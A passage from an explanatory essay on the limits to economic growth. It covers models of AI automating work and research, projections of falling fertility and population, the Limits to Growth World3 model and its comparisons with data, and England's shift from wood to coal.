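Stiglitz replied, in his chapter of the same book, that he was writing about the nearer future. He agreed that exponential growth can't last for ever, if only because the mass of people would one day exceed the mass of the Earth, and he set aside the long-run effects of thermodynamics. He also thought that few resources pose a serious problem, because to do so a resource must be essential, scarce relative to present use, and impossible to recycle, replace or use much more efficiently.

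The objection is convincing for energy as a whole. Lifting a load or melting a tonne of ore takes a minimum amount of energy, however much capital is available, so an elasticity of 1 cannot hold as energy use approaches zero. The objection is much weaker for any single fuel, since solar power can replace oil in many uses and sunlight will not run out on any relevant timescale. It also doesn't establish how high the ceiling is.

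### Machines in place of workers and researchers

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review what happens in such models when AI can do human work. At present machines need people to run them, so adding machines without workers soon brings little benefit. If machines could do every job as well as people, output would be

Y = A · K + B · L

where L is the number of human workers, B is their productivity and A is roughly the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. The economy can then grow exponentially just by building more machines, with no new ideas. If ideas also raise A, growth accelerates.

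This restores the feedback loop that broke in the demographic transition. Extra output again produces extra workers, but the workers are now machines, so their number does not depend on how many children people want. Trammell and Korinek point out that Kremer used essentially the same model for the distant past, with people in place of capital.

Automating research alone has a less certain effect. In a version of Jones's equation, the growth rate of technology is proportional to

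L^λ / A^β

Here L is the number of researchers, λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If machines replace the researchers but production still needs people, growth becomes explosive only if λ is larger than β. Trammell and Korinek cite an economy-wide estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that λ/β is about one-third. At that value, automating research raises the long-run growth rate of technology only from a third to a half of the population's growth rate, although growth could be much faster temporarily. Estimates of λ/β for computer chips and AI software are above one, so research in those fields might accelerate by itself.

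If machines take over both research and production, and no resource is fixed, growth is hyperbolic for any positive λ, however large β is. To see how far a resource would restrain it, Trammell and Korinek assume an elasticity of 1 and a resource share of 5%. With only production automated and technology improving at a constant rate, the long-run result is

growth of output = growth of technology / resource share

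If technology improves by 1% a year, output grows by 20% a year. In today's economy, where labour is the scarce input and capital earns about a third of income, the same progress raises output by 1.5% a year. So the fixed resource prevents endless acceleration, but still allows growth 13 times faster than today's economy would achieve. The result depends heavily on the fixed resource's share of income. If that share were 10%, output would grow by 10% a year, and if it were 25%, by only 4%.

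If research is also automated, growth keeps accelerating as long as λ/β is larger than the resource share. With λ/β at one-third and the resource share at 5%, the resource would have to become much more expensive before it ended the acceleration. If the elasticity is 1, the resource share never rises. In the worked example with an elasticity of 0.5, it passes one-third when output has grown about sevenfold. This is only a rough guide, because the rule strictly applies to a constant share, but it suggests that such a takeoff would start to slow after fewer than three doublings of output.

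Trammell and Korinek consider a hard resource limit unlikely in the foreseeable future. They note that natural resources account for less than 5% of income, with no clear upward trend, and that people use energy at less than 1/5,000 of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. The small income share is weak evidence, because the share in the table above also starts at 5% and output still can't rise more than 20-fold. The sunlight figure is more relevant to the final size of the economy, but it doesn't measure how fast people or machines can build equipment to capture that energy.

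They also examine a less favourable case, in which the elasticity between energy and other inputs remains below 1. Many studies put it far below 1 over short periods and considerably higher over long ones. The resource share may have stayed low only because resource-saving technology kept improving. If the elasticity does remain below 1, output in a fully automated economy eventually rises only as fast as Z · R. Growth then eventually slows if λ is smaller than β, even if machines do all the research. Trammell and Korinek still expect a substantial period of accelerating growth first, if automation comes soon.

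### Scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) quantifies three scenarios for the next few years. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published it in September. The paper models an economy, calibrated mainly to US data, in which AI gradually takes over or assists with cognitive work. The scenarios differ in how much AI can do, how widely people use it, how much it raises productivity and how far it replaces workers. The paper does not assign probabilities to them.

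| Scenario for 2030 | Share of all tasks done with AI | GDP above path without AI | GDP growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 0 | 2.0% |
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| Extreme | 30% | 32.4% | 15.4% |

The model behind these figures has no energy limit. Its only inputs to production are labour and a single kind of capital, which groups computing equipment with all other capital. In the extreme scenario, the economy has 56% more capital in 2030 than it would have had without AI, but the model does not account for whether there would be enough electricity to run it.

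The supply of capital is the model's closest equivalent to a physical constraint. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock rises by 3% for every 1% increase in what its owners can charge for its use. They justify this fairly generous assumption partly by noting that companies can build computing capacity in a year or two. When they reduce the response from 3% to 1%, the extra GDP in the extreme scenario falls from 32% to 21%. With unlimited capital at an unchanged price, it would be 43%. A power shortage might have a similar effect to the 1% response, but the model does not separately represent inputs that money cannot quickly buy.

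Nearly all of the acceleration in the extreme scenario comes from AI spreading to more tasks and improving at them, not from the loop between machines and ideas. AI adds only 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030, partly because research still depends on physical tasks and the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics. Growth of 15% a year would therefore become a lasting takeoff only if AI kept spreading and improving well beyond 2030, or if machines also began to do the physical work.

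## Birth rates and the size of the future population

Population could limit growth by being too large or too small. Malthus feared that there would be too many people for the land to feed. In models where people produce the ideas that drive growth, the danger is a shrinking population, which would produce fewer and fewer ideas. Birth rates have fallen so far since the 1960s that economists now take this second possibility seriously.

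### Births since 1950

World population grew fastest in 1963, according to Population Connection (2024), an advocacy group that uses United Nations data. Johansen and Sornette, using older figures, put the peak in 1970. Growth has since slowed from about 2% a year to about 0.9%.

Demographers usually measure births by the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life if birth rates at each age stayed as they are today. The world average was about five in the 1950s and 1960s, 3.3 in 1990 and 2.2 in 2024, according to the United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025). Where few children die, a population needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself. More than two-thirds of the world's people now live in countries below that level.

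The decline began at very different times, as the Pew Research Center's *5 facts about global fertility trends* shows from UN figures and projections:

| Region | Births per woman, 2025 | Projected for 2100 | Falls below replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern America | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1972 |
| Europe | 1.4 | slightly higher | 1975 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2014 |
| Asia | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2019 |
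| Oceania | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2028 |
| Africa | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2091 |

In 1950 the fertility rate was 5.8 births per woman in Latin America and 6.5 in Africa. The rate can exaggerate a fall, because it dips temporarily when women have the same number of children but later in life, and women in most low-fertility countries are having children later. But the number of births worldwide has also fallen, from a peak of 146 million in 2012 to 132 million in 2024.

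### When population will peak

The United Nations' latest projection, *World Population Prospects 2024*, shows the world's population rising from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falling to 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier.

Population can keep growing for decades after families become small, because past growth has left the world with many young people who have not yet had children. This momentum accounts for 79% of the increase the UN expects by 2054.

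Other forecasters expect an earlier peak. In *Terra Incognita*, the economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) argue that the world is probably already below replacement. They disagree with the UN partly about the threshold, which they put at about 2.2 births per woman globally. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, explains that the threshold is higher because more children die in poor countries. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also think the UN still overestimates births. In recent data, 37 countries recorded 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%.

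*Global population could peak below 9 billion in 2050s*, from the research initiative Earth4All, projects the earliest peak, in a scenario where development continues much as it has for the past 50 years. *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute in Austria, is closer to the UN's projection.

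| Projection | Peak population | Date of peak |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | 10.3 billion | mid-2080s |
| IIASA, central scenario | about 10 billion | about 2080 |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick | about 9 billion | about 2056 |
| Earth4All, development as before | 8.6 billion | 2050 |

The world's population may peak lower than the UN projects, because the UN has overestimated fertility before. In 2013 it projected 2.4 births per woman for 2024, and the actual figure was 2.2. Even the UN's projected peak is only about 24% above today's population, and the world economy has been growing by that much every six years. Future demand for energy and materials therefore depends far more on how much each person or machine uses than on the number of people.

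Sub-Saharan Africa is the main exception. Its population is growing by about 2.5% a year, faster than the world population ever has, and Population Connection expects it to rise from 1.2 billion to 3.4 billion by 2100. If that figure and the UN's world total are right, the rest of the world will have slightly fewer people in 2100 than it has now. Malthusian shortages of land or water are still possible in particular countries, even if the world as a whole avoids them.

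Population projections beyond 2100 vary too widely to narrow down the size of the future population much. In IIASA's central scenario, fertility settles at 1.75 births per woman and population falls to about 4.2 billion by 2300. Other assumptions give populations from about one billion to more than 15 billion.

### Why families became smaller

In the demographic transition, deaths usually fall first. Births stay high for a time, so the population grows quickly, and growth slows when births fall too. In Europe and Northern America, births began to fall in the nineteenth century, and the decline was complete by the early or mid-twentieth century. In Latin America and eastern Asia, the decline started later and was much faster.

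The United Nations attributes the fall in births to two processes. As economies industrialise, large families bring fewer benefits, more children survive, and parents spend more on each child's schooling, food and health. Contraception and new attitudes to family size also spread. Better survival means parents need fewer births to raise a given number of children, but it does not explain why they now raise fewer.

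Galor worked out an answer with David Weil in *Population, Technology, and Growth* (2000). In their model, parents value both the number of their children and what those children will be able to earn. Raising a child takes time, and educating one takes more:

children = share of time spent on children / (basic time per child + schooling time per child)

Suppose a couple would like to spend 30% of their time on children, and each unschooled child takes 5%. If they have to work 80% of the time to subsist, they have 20% left, enough for four children. If wages rise until 70% is enough to subsist, they can have six. Up to this point, higher income leads to more births, as Malthus expected.

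Further wage rises do not lead to a seventh child, because each hour spent with the children now means more lost earnings. If technology then starts to change quickly, education becomes more valuable because it helps people adapt to new methods. If parents add schooling that takes 10% of their time per child, each child takes 15% instead of 5%, so the 30% of their time that they spend on children is enough for only two. Those children are better educated, which speeds up technological change and makes schooling even more valuable.

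The model uses a single mechanism to explain why technology once led to more people and later to fewer. It fits the old pattern, in which richer and better-educated people were the first to have fewer children, but it fits recent declines less well. According to the abstract of *Terra Incognita* (reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World*, 2026), the recent fall is concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. Using data for 236 countries since 1950, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick separated a worldwide component of fertility from each country's own trend. The worldwide component peaked in 1978. Of the national trends, 219 are downward and none is levelling off.

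They found that none of the usual explanations, including income, childcare and women's education, accounts for this pattern. They conjecture that modern life makes it hard to have a third child and easy to have none. Fernández-Villaverde (2026) also argues this in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*. They add that, because nobody can have a fraction of a child, a small change in circumstances can move average fertility from 1.8 to 1.3. That fall still requires half of all women to have one child fewer. "Modernity" is also a very broad cause, and it is hard to test against the narrower ones it is meant to replace.

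### Prosperity and scarcity

Whatever slowed population growth, it was not the scarce food and falling wages that Malthus described. Cereal production per person rose by about a third between 1961 and 2023, while population growth more than halved. World life expectancy has risen by 8.4 years since 1995, to 73.3.

A defender of Malthus could reply that although food is now cheap in rich cities, housing near good jobs and parents' time have become scarce. Growing richer may not help, because people bid up the price of well-located land and parents give up more pay for each hour they spend with a child. The United Nations reports that people in low-fertility countries tend to have fewer children than they want, so something other than preference must be limiting how many they have.

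Singapore's fertility rate fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in a decade, despite great wealth and large payments to parents. Aris treats this as evidence against the idea that people would have more children if they could afford them. But Singapore is one of the most crowded places on Earth, so a shortage of space could also explain its low fertility. Poland spent 3.6% of its national income on family benefits in 2021, and the Pew Research Center finds little evidence that such policies raise fertility anywhere.

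Shortages of housing and time probably reduce births in some places, but they explain the worldwide decline poorly, since Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found that housing costs do not account for its pattern. Neither shortage would lead to the famine and overshoot described in the collapse reading.

### Jones's empty planet

With fewer people, each would have a larger share of the Earth's resources, but there would also be fewer new ideas. *The long run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, by Eden and Kuruc, compares the two effects and concludes that the loss of ideas outweighs the gain in resources per person. Its main evidence is that the small share of world income going to natural resources showed no trend over half a century in which population doubled.

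A rough calculation gives a similar answer. With a resource share of 5% and an elasticity of substitution of 1, doubling the population lowers income per person by about 3%, because each person has half as much of the resource. In Jones's model of invention, with the economy-wide estimate of one-third for λ/β, the same doubling eventually raises technology by about 26%. If resources became very hard to replace, crowding would lower income per person much more, and this loss could outweigh the gain from technology.

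In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Charles Jones worked out what happens to growth if population keeps falling. He calls the result the "Empty Planet", after a book by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson.

Let a fixed share of people do research, and let the growth rate of technology again be proportional to L^λ / A^β, with λ set to 1 and L the number of researchers. If population falls by a fraction d each year, so does L. The total amount of research that people will ever do is then finite. With d at 0.5%, all future generations together do only as much research as today's population would do in 200 years. Technology therefore approaches a ceiling:

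A(final) = A(today) · (1 + β · g / d)^(1/β)

where g is the current growth rate of technology. If β is zero, the formula becomes A(today) · e^(g/d). Living standards level off with technology, while the population shrinks towards nothing.

The table assumes that technology now improves by 1% a year and that income per person rises in proportion to it.

| Yearly fall in population | Final income, today = 1, β = 0 | Final income, today = 1, β = 3 |
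|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 55 | 2.4 |
| 0.5% | 7.4 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 2% | 1.6 | 1.4 |

With β at 3, which corresponds to the estimate of one-third, people in a shrinking population never become even three times as rich as they are now. But the shrinking population causes little of the slowdown in the first century, because ideas become harder to find even if the population is constant. After 100 years, technology is improving by 0.18% a year if the population falls by 0.5% a year, and by 0.25% if it stays constant. With a constant population, however, technology keeps improving without limit.

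The result depends on fertility staying below replacement for centuries. At 1.4 births per woman, each generation is two-thirds the size of the one before, so ten billion people would become about 170 million in 300 years. Geruso and Spears (2023) warn that such a small population might be more vulnerable to extinction. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick argue that no economic force pushes fertility back up to the replacement rate of 2.1. Fertility could still rise if governments found policies that work, or if groups with large families became a bigger part of the population.

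Jones also has to assume that the research done per person cannot rise forever. Many talented people still have no chance to become scientists, so the number of researchers could grow for decades while population falls. This would raise the ceiling but not remove it, because the share of people doing research cannot exceed 100%. Machines that do research would remove the ceiling if people could keep building more of them.

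### The "cancelled" singularity

The blogger Scott Alexander applied similar reasoning to the past in *1960*, a 2019 Slate Star Codex post. He credits most of its good ideas to a conversation with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. For most of history, the world economy took less and less time to double, a trend that pointed to infinite growth in the early twenty-first century. Around 1960 the doubling time stopped falling. Alexander's explanation is that the loop in Kremer's model broke when richer parents stopped having more children, so greater wealth no longer led to more people and therefore more inventors.

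On this view, total output stayed on its old growth curve through the Industrial Revolution. Output began to grow faster than people could reproduce, so the gains went into higher incomes. Machines did some of the work a larger population would have done, but they could not invent anything. Hanson, by contrast, treats industry as a new mode of growth.

Alexander labels the post "very speculative". The data are a weak basis for it because the long records of output and population are not independent. Alexander also admits that the British figures fit a hyperbola only between about 1650 and 1850.

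The word "cancelled" may also overstate the effect of the demographic transition, because human biology limits how fast populations can grow. Few human groups have sustained growth of 4% a year, and the doomsday formula would have required more than that after 2002. Even if people had kept having as many children as they could feed, the population would have fallen below the formula's curve within about four decades of 1960.

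The causal claim is more convincing because it agrees with the growth models of Kremer and Jones. It also leads to the post's most important suggestion, that AI could restore the loop by turning wealth into researchers again. More money would pay for more AI systems, whose discoveries would bring in more money. Alexander thinks this could work even if the systems were not much more intelligent than people, until some other bottleneck limited growth.

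For that to happen, AI would have to replace researchers rather than just help them. When a reader suggested that AI would first make scientists more productive, Alexander agreed but doubted this would be enough. An assistant that doubles a scientist's output gives a large one-time gain, and a second assistant may add little. AI already speeds up some research, but the loop works only if progress keeps accelerating as people spend more on it.

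AI would also have to do almost all the steps of research, including experiments. If machines did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their present speed, research would go at most ten times as fast. That would be a huge gain, but further spending on AI would not increase it.

Trammell and Korinek found that even complete automation of research might not make growth explosive if production still needs people. Explosive growth is much more likely if machines also do the physical work.

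Finally, money has to be able to buy more AI researchers. Each one needs chips and electricity. If companies double their spending while the supply of either stays fixed, they will mostly pay higher prices for the same number of machines.

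## The Limits to Growth model and its comparison with data

The growth models of Kremer, Stiglitz and Jones each study one or two constraints. World3, the computer simulation behind *The Limits to Growth*, combines several, so easing one shortage can cause another. Donella Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built it for the Club of Rome, a private group of scientists, officials and business people. Their 1972 book sold millions of copies and is the best-known version of the view that growth ends in collapse.

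### How World3 produces a collapse

World3 simulates the world step by step from 1900 to 2100. It has five linked parts: population, industry, food, non-renewable resources and pollution. Every quantity is a world total or average, so the model does not represent separate countries. The modellers chose the constants so that the results roughly matched history from 1900 to 1970.

Two feedback loops drive growth in the model. People have children, who have children of their own 15 to 30 years later. Factories produce output, and people invest part of it in more factories. Other loops hold growth back, because a larger economy uses up resources, wears out farmland and gives off more pollution.

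If these brakes worked at once and did no lasting damage, growth could level off smoothly along a logistic curve. In World3 they work after a delay, which for pollution is about 20 years. If emissions grow by 4% a year, they will be 2.2 times as large by the time today's emissions cause harm.

Overshoot also lowers the carrying capacity. Suppose land that could feed 100 people has to feed 120, and overuse wears it down until it can feed only 80. The population then falls to 80 or fewer instead of settling back to 100.

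### A run in which resources absorb the capital

*Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (Turner, 2014) describes the best-known run, which the modellers called the standard run and later writers call "business as usual". In this run, extracting resources takes only 5% of the world's capital while more than half of the original resources remain. The share then rises steeply because the remaining ores and fuels are poorer and harder to reach, and it reaches 50% when 30% of the resources are left.

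A made-up example shows why this ends growth. Suppose the world has 100 units of capital, of which 7 wear out each year. Capital outside the resource sector produces output worth a fifth of its own value each year, and people invest half of that output.

| Share of capital used for extraction | Output | Investment | Wear | Change in capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 9.5 | 7 | +2.5 |
| 30% | 14 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
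| 50% | 10 | 5 | 7 | −2 |

Growth stops when extraction takes 30% of capital. From then on the economy shrinks, although plenty of resources are still in the ground. Each further tonne takes more capital to extract than the last.

In the business-as-usual run, industrial output per person starts to fall steeply in about 2015. Farms receive fewer industrial inputs and pollution damages their land, so food per person falls too. Health services also decline, and the death rate rises from about 2020. From about 2030, the population falls by roughly half a billion per decade. Living standards end up close to those of the early twentieth century.

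### The main scenarios

The 1972 book has twelve scenarios, and the modellers published revised versions in 1992 and 2004. Later comparisons with data focus on four of the scenarios. *Update to Limits to Growth* (Herrington, 2021) describes the 2004 versions of all four. The table's dates for business as usual come from Turner's account of the 1972 version.

| Scenario | Main assumptions | End of growth | Cause of decline |
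|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical patterns continue | Industry about 2015, population about 2030 | Resource depletion |
| Doubled resources | As above, with twice the resources | About 2030 | Pollution |
| Comprehensive technology | Doubled resources and exceptionally fast technical progress | About 2030 | Rising cost of technology |
| Stabilized world | The same technology, small families and a limit on industrial output | Population levels off this century | No decline |

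When use is growing, doubling the resources delays their exhaustion less than one might expect. In one of the modellers' estimates, the world in 1970 had enough resources for 250 years at that year's rate of use. If use grows by 4% a year, they last about 61 years. Twice the resources would last 77 years, and ten times would last 117. In the model, larger resources let industry keep growing until pollution, rather than resource depletion, causes the decline.

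Technology faces a similar problem in the 1972 version. Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, lists its assumptions: practically unlimited resources, recycling of 75% of materials, doubled farm yields, and a cut in pollution to a quarter of its 1970 level. Two doublings of output cancel that cut, and they take only 35 years at 4% growth. The collapse still happens, but late in the twenty-first century. In the 2004 version, technology keeps improving by up to 4% a year. Its rising cost takes capital away from other uses, and the decline is moderate.

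Only the stabilized world avoids a decline. In it, people have two children on average, prefer health and education to more goods, and deliberately limit industrial output. Limiting growth is not enough without better technology. In a run where population stops growing in 1975 and industrial capital in 1985, living standards hold up for a time, but resource shortages eventually reduce industrial output.

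### The claim about the year 2000

*The Limits to Growth* concluded that growth would reach its limits within a hundred years if existing trends continued. Critics often say, wrongly, that the book predicted exhausted resources and collapse by 2000. Turner showed in 2008 that the world economy is still growing in 2000 in all of the book's scenarios.

Turner traces the mistake partly to a 1972 review in the *New York Times*, in which three economists misread a table of mineral reserves. By 2002 even the United Nations Environment Programme was repeating the claim about collapse.

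The table was still a poor guide to the future. It estimated how many years each mineral and fuel would last if use kept growing, first with known reserves and then with five times as much. Goff points out that, even by the fivefold estimate, oil and natural gas should have run out by 2024. These figures were calculated separately from World3, but they made resources look scarcer than they were.

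### Comparisons with data

Turner's 2008 study compared three of the 1972 scenarios with data for 1970–2000, leaving out the one with doubled resources. He covered eight variables: population, births, deaths, food, services, industrial output, pollution and remaining resources. Some could not be measured directly, so he used proxies such as electricity consumption and literacy for services, and carbon dioxide in the air for pollution.

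His main measure of fit was the typical error as a fraction of the average:

error = √(average of (model − data)²) / average of data

The business-as-usual scenario fitted the data best, with an error below 20% for everything except the death rate. In 2000 its food per person was within about 5% of the data, and its industrial output per person was within 15%. Its population matched closely, but only because errors in births and deaths cancelled out. The technology and stabilized scenarios overestimated food and underestimated pollution.

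The weakest comparison was for resources, whose depletion causes the collapse in the business-as-usual run. Turner assumed that metals would not run short and counted only fuels. His low estimate of the original stock, which left out most coal, was 60,000 exajoules, and his high estimate was 150,000. By 2000 people had used 24% of the low estimate or 9% of the high one. If they used a steady 500 exajoules a year after that, half the stock would be gone in about 2031 on the low estimate and about 2123 on the high one. Extraction starts to absorb much more capital at that halfway point. The low estimate fits the business-as-usual run, and the high one fits the technology scenario.

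In 2014 Turner extended the comparison to 2010, again found that the business-as-usual scenario fitted best, and warned that collapse might begin in about 2015. Quiggin (2015), in *Is global collapse imminent?*, described this warning as "a pretty big call". Turner's industrial data ended in 2007, so they could not show whether output was close to a peak.

Herrington compared the 2004 versions of the four scenarios with more recent data, and added human welfare and humanity's ecological footprint to Turner's eight variables. A scenario counted as the closest fit for a variable if it matched the data better than the others and, with few exceptions, stayed within margins of 20% for the latest level and the typical error, and 50% for the latest rate of change. Comprehensive technology was closest seven times, doubled resources six, business as usual four and the stabilized world three. The comparison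 was inconclusive for two variables.

The difference between seven and six is too small to mean much, especially since tied scenarios each scored a point. Herrington's resource data also could not show whether the original stock was the normal or the doubled one, because she used the same curve of remaining resources for both. A stock twice as large should lose a smaller fraction for the same amount of use.

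In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) went further and changed the model's constants to fit data from the past 50 years. Their program varied 35 constants one at a time and kept the changes that reduced the overall error. The table, where lower numbers are better, compares the result with two of the older scenarios.

| | Recalibrated | Business as usual | Doubled resources |
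|---|---|---|---|
| Overall error | 0.272 | 0.332 | 0.347 |
| Population | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| Industrial output | 0.474 | 0.806 | 1.546 |
| Food per person | 1.108 | 1.059 | 0.991 |
| Pollution | 0.337 | 0.675 | 0.387 |
| Resources | 0.757 | 0.703 | 0.873 |
| Human welfare | 0.178 | 0.089 | 0.112 |

The recalibrated model fits better than business as usual overall, but worse for food, resources and welfare. For food, industry, pollution and resources, the measure compares yearly growth rates, so the value of 1.108 for food means the typical error was larger than the average growth rate.

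Some of the new constants are hard to believe. The share of working-age people in the labour force rose from 75% to 102%, which is impossible. The time needed to develop urban and industrial land fell from ten years to about six months. The average life of industrial capital rose from 2 years to 15, which mostly corrects an implausible starting value, since real factories last far longer than two years. With so many constants to adjust, the program could improve the fit without making the model more realistic.

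In the recalibrated run, resource depletion causes a collapse between 2024 and 2030. Nebel and colleagues warn that the model's relationships hold only while the curves are rising, because people would reorganise the economy during a collapse. They also consider the timing of the peak unreliable.

A later article, *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, checked this forecast against world production of motor vehicles. Industrial output should have slumped by 2025, but vehicle production did not. Vehicles are only one industry, but world energy use also grew in 2025. Turner's date of about 2015 was not borne out either, since Nebel and colleagues found slower growth in industrial production but no turning point. They noted that the death rate rose in 2020 for the first time since 1964, but the Covid-19 pandemic explains that rise without a resource shortage.

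### Why a good fit says little about collapse

The scenarios differ greatly after 2030, but the 2004 versions stay close together until about 2020. Herrington found that the doubled-resources scenario, which ends in collapse, hardly differs before then from the technology scenario, which ends in a moderate decline. Data that match both scenarios therefore can't be used to predict which outcome will follow.

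The older scenarios diverged sooner, which is why Turner could choose between them. But the technology and stabilized runs assume large policy changes, so their poor fit mainly shows that governments did not make those changes. It doesn't show that carrying on as before leads to collapse.

The parts of World3 that cause collapse had hardly begun to operate in the years Turner studied. In 2000 more than three-quarters of the fuel remained even on his low estimate, so extraction still took about 5% of capital. Pollution was two to three times its 1970 level, but in World3 it has to reach 40 times the 1970 level to shorten average life by 10%. A good fit up to 2000 supports the model's account of growth, but it provides almost no evidence about how much harm scarce resources or heavy pollution would do.

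Turner partly accepts this. He argues that a serious flaw in one part of the model would spoil the fit elsewhere, which is reasonable for the parts that were active. He also says that full confirmation would require either an actual collapse or independent evidence for the model's thresholds. That evidence is scarce. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) recalibrated the doubled-resources scenario and noted that the model's assumptions about resources and persistent pollution are hard to check against available data.

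The early signs of a decline have not appeared on schedule. In all four of Herrington's scenarios, food per person was already falling in the latest five-year period, while the actual figure was still rising. *Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst, 2020), the thesis Herrington wrote under an earlier name, notes that the death rate had also begun to rise in the scenarios but not in the data. Although the trends were opposite, the scenario and actual levels were still fairly close.

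The 1992 version, published as *Beyond the Limits*, did worse on food. According to Nordhaus's *Lethal Model 2* (1992), food per person in this version's basic scenario peaks in 1994 and falls by 40% over the next three decades. Nothing like that has happened. This doesn't rule out a later collapse, but it shows that World3 can be badly wrong about when a limit will start to matter.

### Nordhaus's criticisms and the replies

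The economist William Nordhaus was World3's most persistent critic. He objected that the model has no continuing technical progress and that producers in it cannot replace scarce inputs such as land with plentiful ones. In the 1972 version, industry could not spend capital on reducing pollution. He argued that these assumptions make decline inevitable, so changing the amounts of resources or food does not prevent it.

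He illustrated this with a small model in which the elasticity of substitution is 1. Labour receives 60% of income, capital 20%, land 10% and resources 10%. Population grows by 1% a year, and people use up 0.5% of the remaining resources each year. Income per person keeps rising if technology improves faster than

(0.1 + 0.1) × 1% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 0.25% a year

The first term is the loss from having more people share the same land and resources, and the second is the loss from depletion. Technology in the rich countries had historically improved by 1% to 2% a year, four to eight times as fast as necessary. Without technical progress, living standards fall in the same model.

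Nordhaus did not conclude that collapse is impossible. He listed four "lethal conditions", any of which would end growth if technology did not offset it:

- Production depends on an exhaustible resource with no good substitute.
- Food production depends on a fixed amount of land in the same way.
- Population rises whenever incomes do, as Malthus thought.
- Pollution rises in proportion to output and becomes catastrophic above some threshold.

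Markets would not remove these dangers, because a high price can show that something is scarce but cannot create more of it. Nordhaus concluded that theory alone cannot settle the dispute, which is about facts, above all the speed of technical progress and the ease of substitution.

Nordhaus claimed in 1973 that Forrester's earlier world model, on which World3 builds, used no real data. Forrester, Low and Mass (1974) replied in *The debate on World dynamics*. Ugo Bardi, a supporter of World3, explains their main point in a book extract published by Resilience, *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (2018). Nordhaus had compared a single equation, for the effect of living standards on births, with data in which other influences were changing too. When Forrester's team ran the whole model, births fell with rising income roughly as they do in reality. This is a good answer on births,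 but it doesn't address substitution or technical progress.

Turner replies that the model doesn't need prices, because its constants already reflect how people responded to scarcity in the past. But the historical period ended in 1970, before the world had used half of its resources. The model assumes that extraction costs rise steeply after the halfway point, based on cases such as oil exploration in the United States. Better drilling or a switch to solar power could make that assumption wrong. Turner says that replacing fossil fuels with renewable energy would be roughly equivalent to unlimited resources in the model, though he doubts that renewables could supply energy fast enough.

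Herrington replies that the technology scenario still ends in decline, even though it is already very optimistic by historical standards. This is the strongest answer to Nordhaus because it allows for rapid progress. But it depends on World3's assumptions about the cost of new technology, which no comparison with data has tested.

Critics also found that changing three of the industrial constants by 10% from 1970 onwards greatly altered the results. Turner repeated the test and found that the changes delayed the collapse by decades but did not prevent it. This gives both sides some support, because the overshoot pattern is robust within World3 but its timing is sensitive to these constants, and a delay of decades leaves time for inventions that the model omits.

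### What automation would require

World3 does not include machines that do research or take over human work in general. The modellers could introduce better technology in a chosen year, and in later versions the simulated society also develops it in response to a target, such as a desired level of pollution. But a richer economy in the model does not invent faster because it can afford more researchers.

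To represent automation, the model would need a workforce of machines that grows with investment, so that a shrinking human population would not hold back production. It would also need a stock of knowledge that grows with the number of human and machine researchers, as in Jones's equation. New knowledge would have to lower the cost of extraction, recycling and pollution control as well as raise output, because otherwise a takeoff in the model would just exhaust the resources sooner.

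The model would also have to track energy and materials separately, rather than as a single stock of resources, because machines can recycle metals if they have the energy, and sunlight does not run out. It would have to include the time it takes to build mines, power plants and factories.

Delays in responding to damage would matter more if growth accelerated. At 4% annual growth, a two-year delay lets the cause of the damage grow by 8%. If output doubles every year, the same delay lets it grow fourfold. Automated research might detect damage sooner and find remedies faster, but a faster-growing economy would not make a forest or a fishery recover more quickly.

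## Past shortages and the link between energy use and output

The collapse in World3 depends partly on people being unable to switch to another resource when one becomes expensive. People have often feared a shortage and then found a way around it, but in some cases they found none. Statistics on energy and income suggest how much more energy a fast-growing economy would need.

### England's move from wood to coal

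In the 1560s England and Wales got about nine-tenths of their energy from plants, wind and water. Firewood provided heat, while people and animals did most of the mechanical work. Almost all of this energy was a flow that depended on land area.

Wrigley (2010), in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, estimates that matching the heat from England's coal would have taken two or three million acres of woodland in 1700 and 11 million by 1800, more than a third of the country. By these figures, an acre of woodland yields about as much heat each year as a ton of coal, so replacing the coal that England mined each year in the 1850s would have taken 52 million acres, more than England's total area of 32 million.

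The table gives yearly energy use in England and Wales in petajoules, or thousandths of an exajoule. "Other" covers food, animal feed, firewood, wind and water.

| Period | Coal | Other | Coal's share | Gigajoules per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1560s | 7 | 58 | 11% | 21 |
| 1700–09 | 84 | 85 | 50% | 30 |
| 1750–59 | 141 | 90 | 61% | 35 |
| 1800–09 | 409 | 108 | 79% | 52 |
| 1850–59 | 1,689 | 146 | 92% | 97 |

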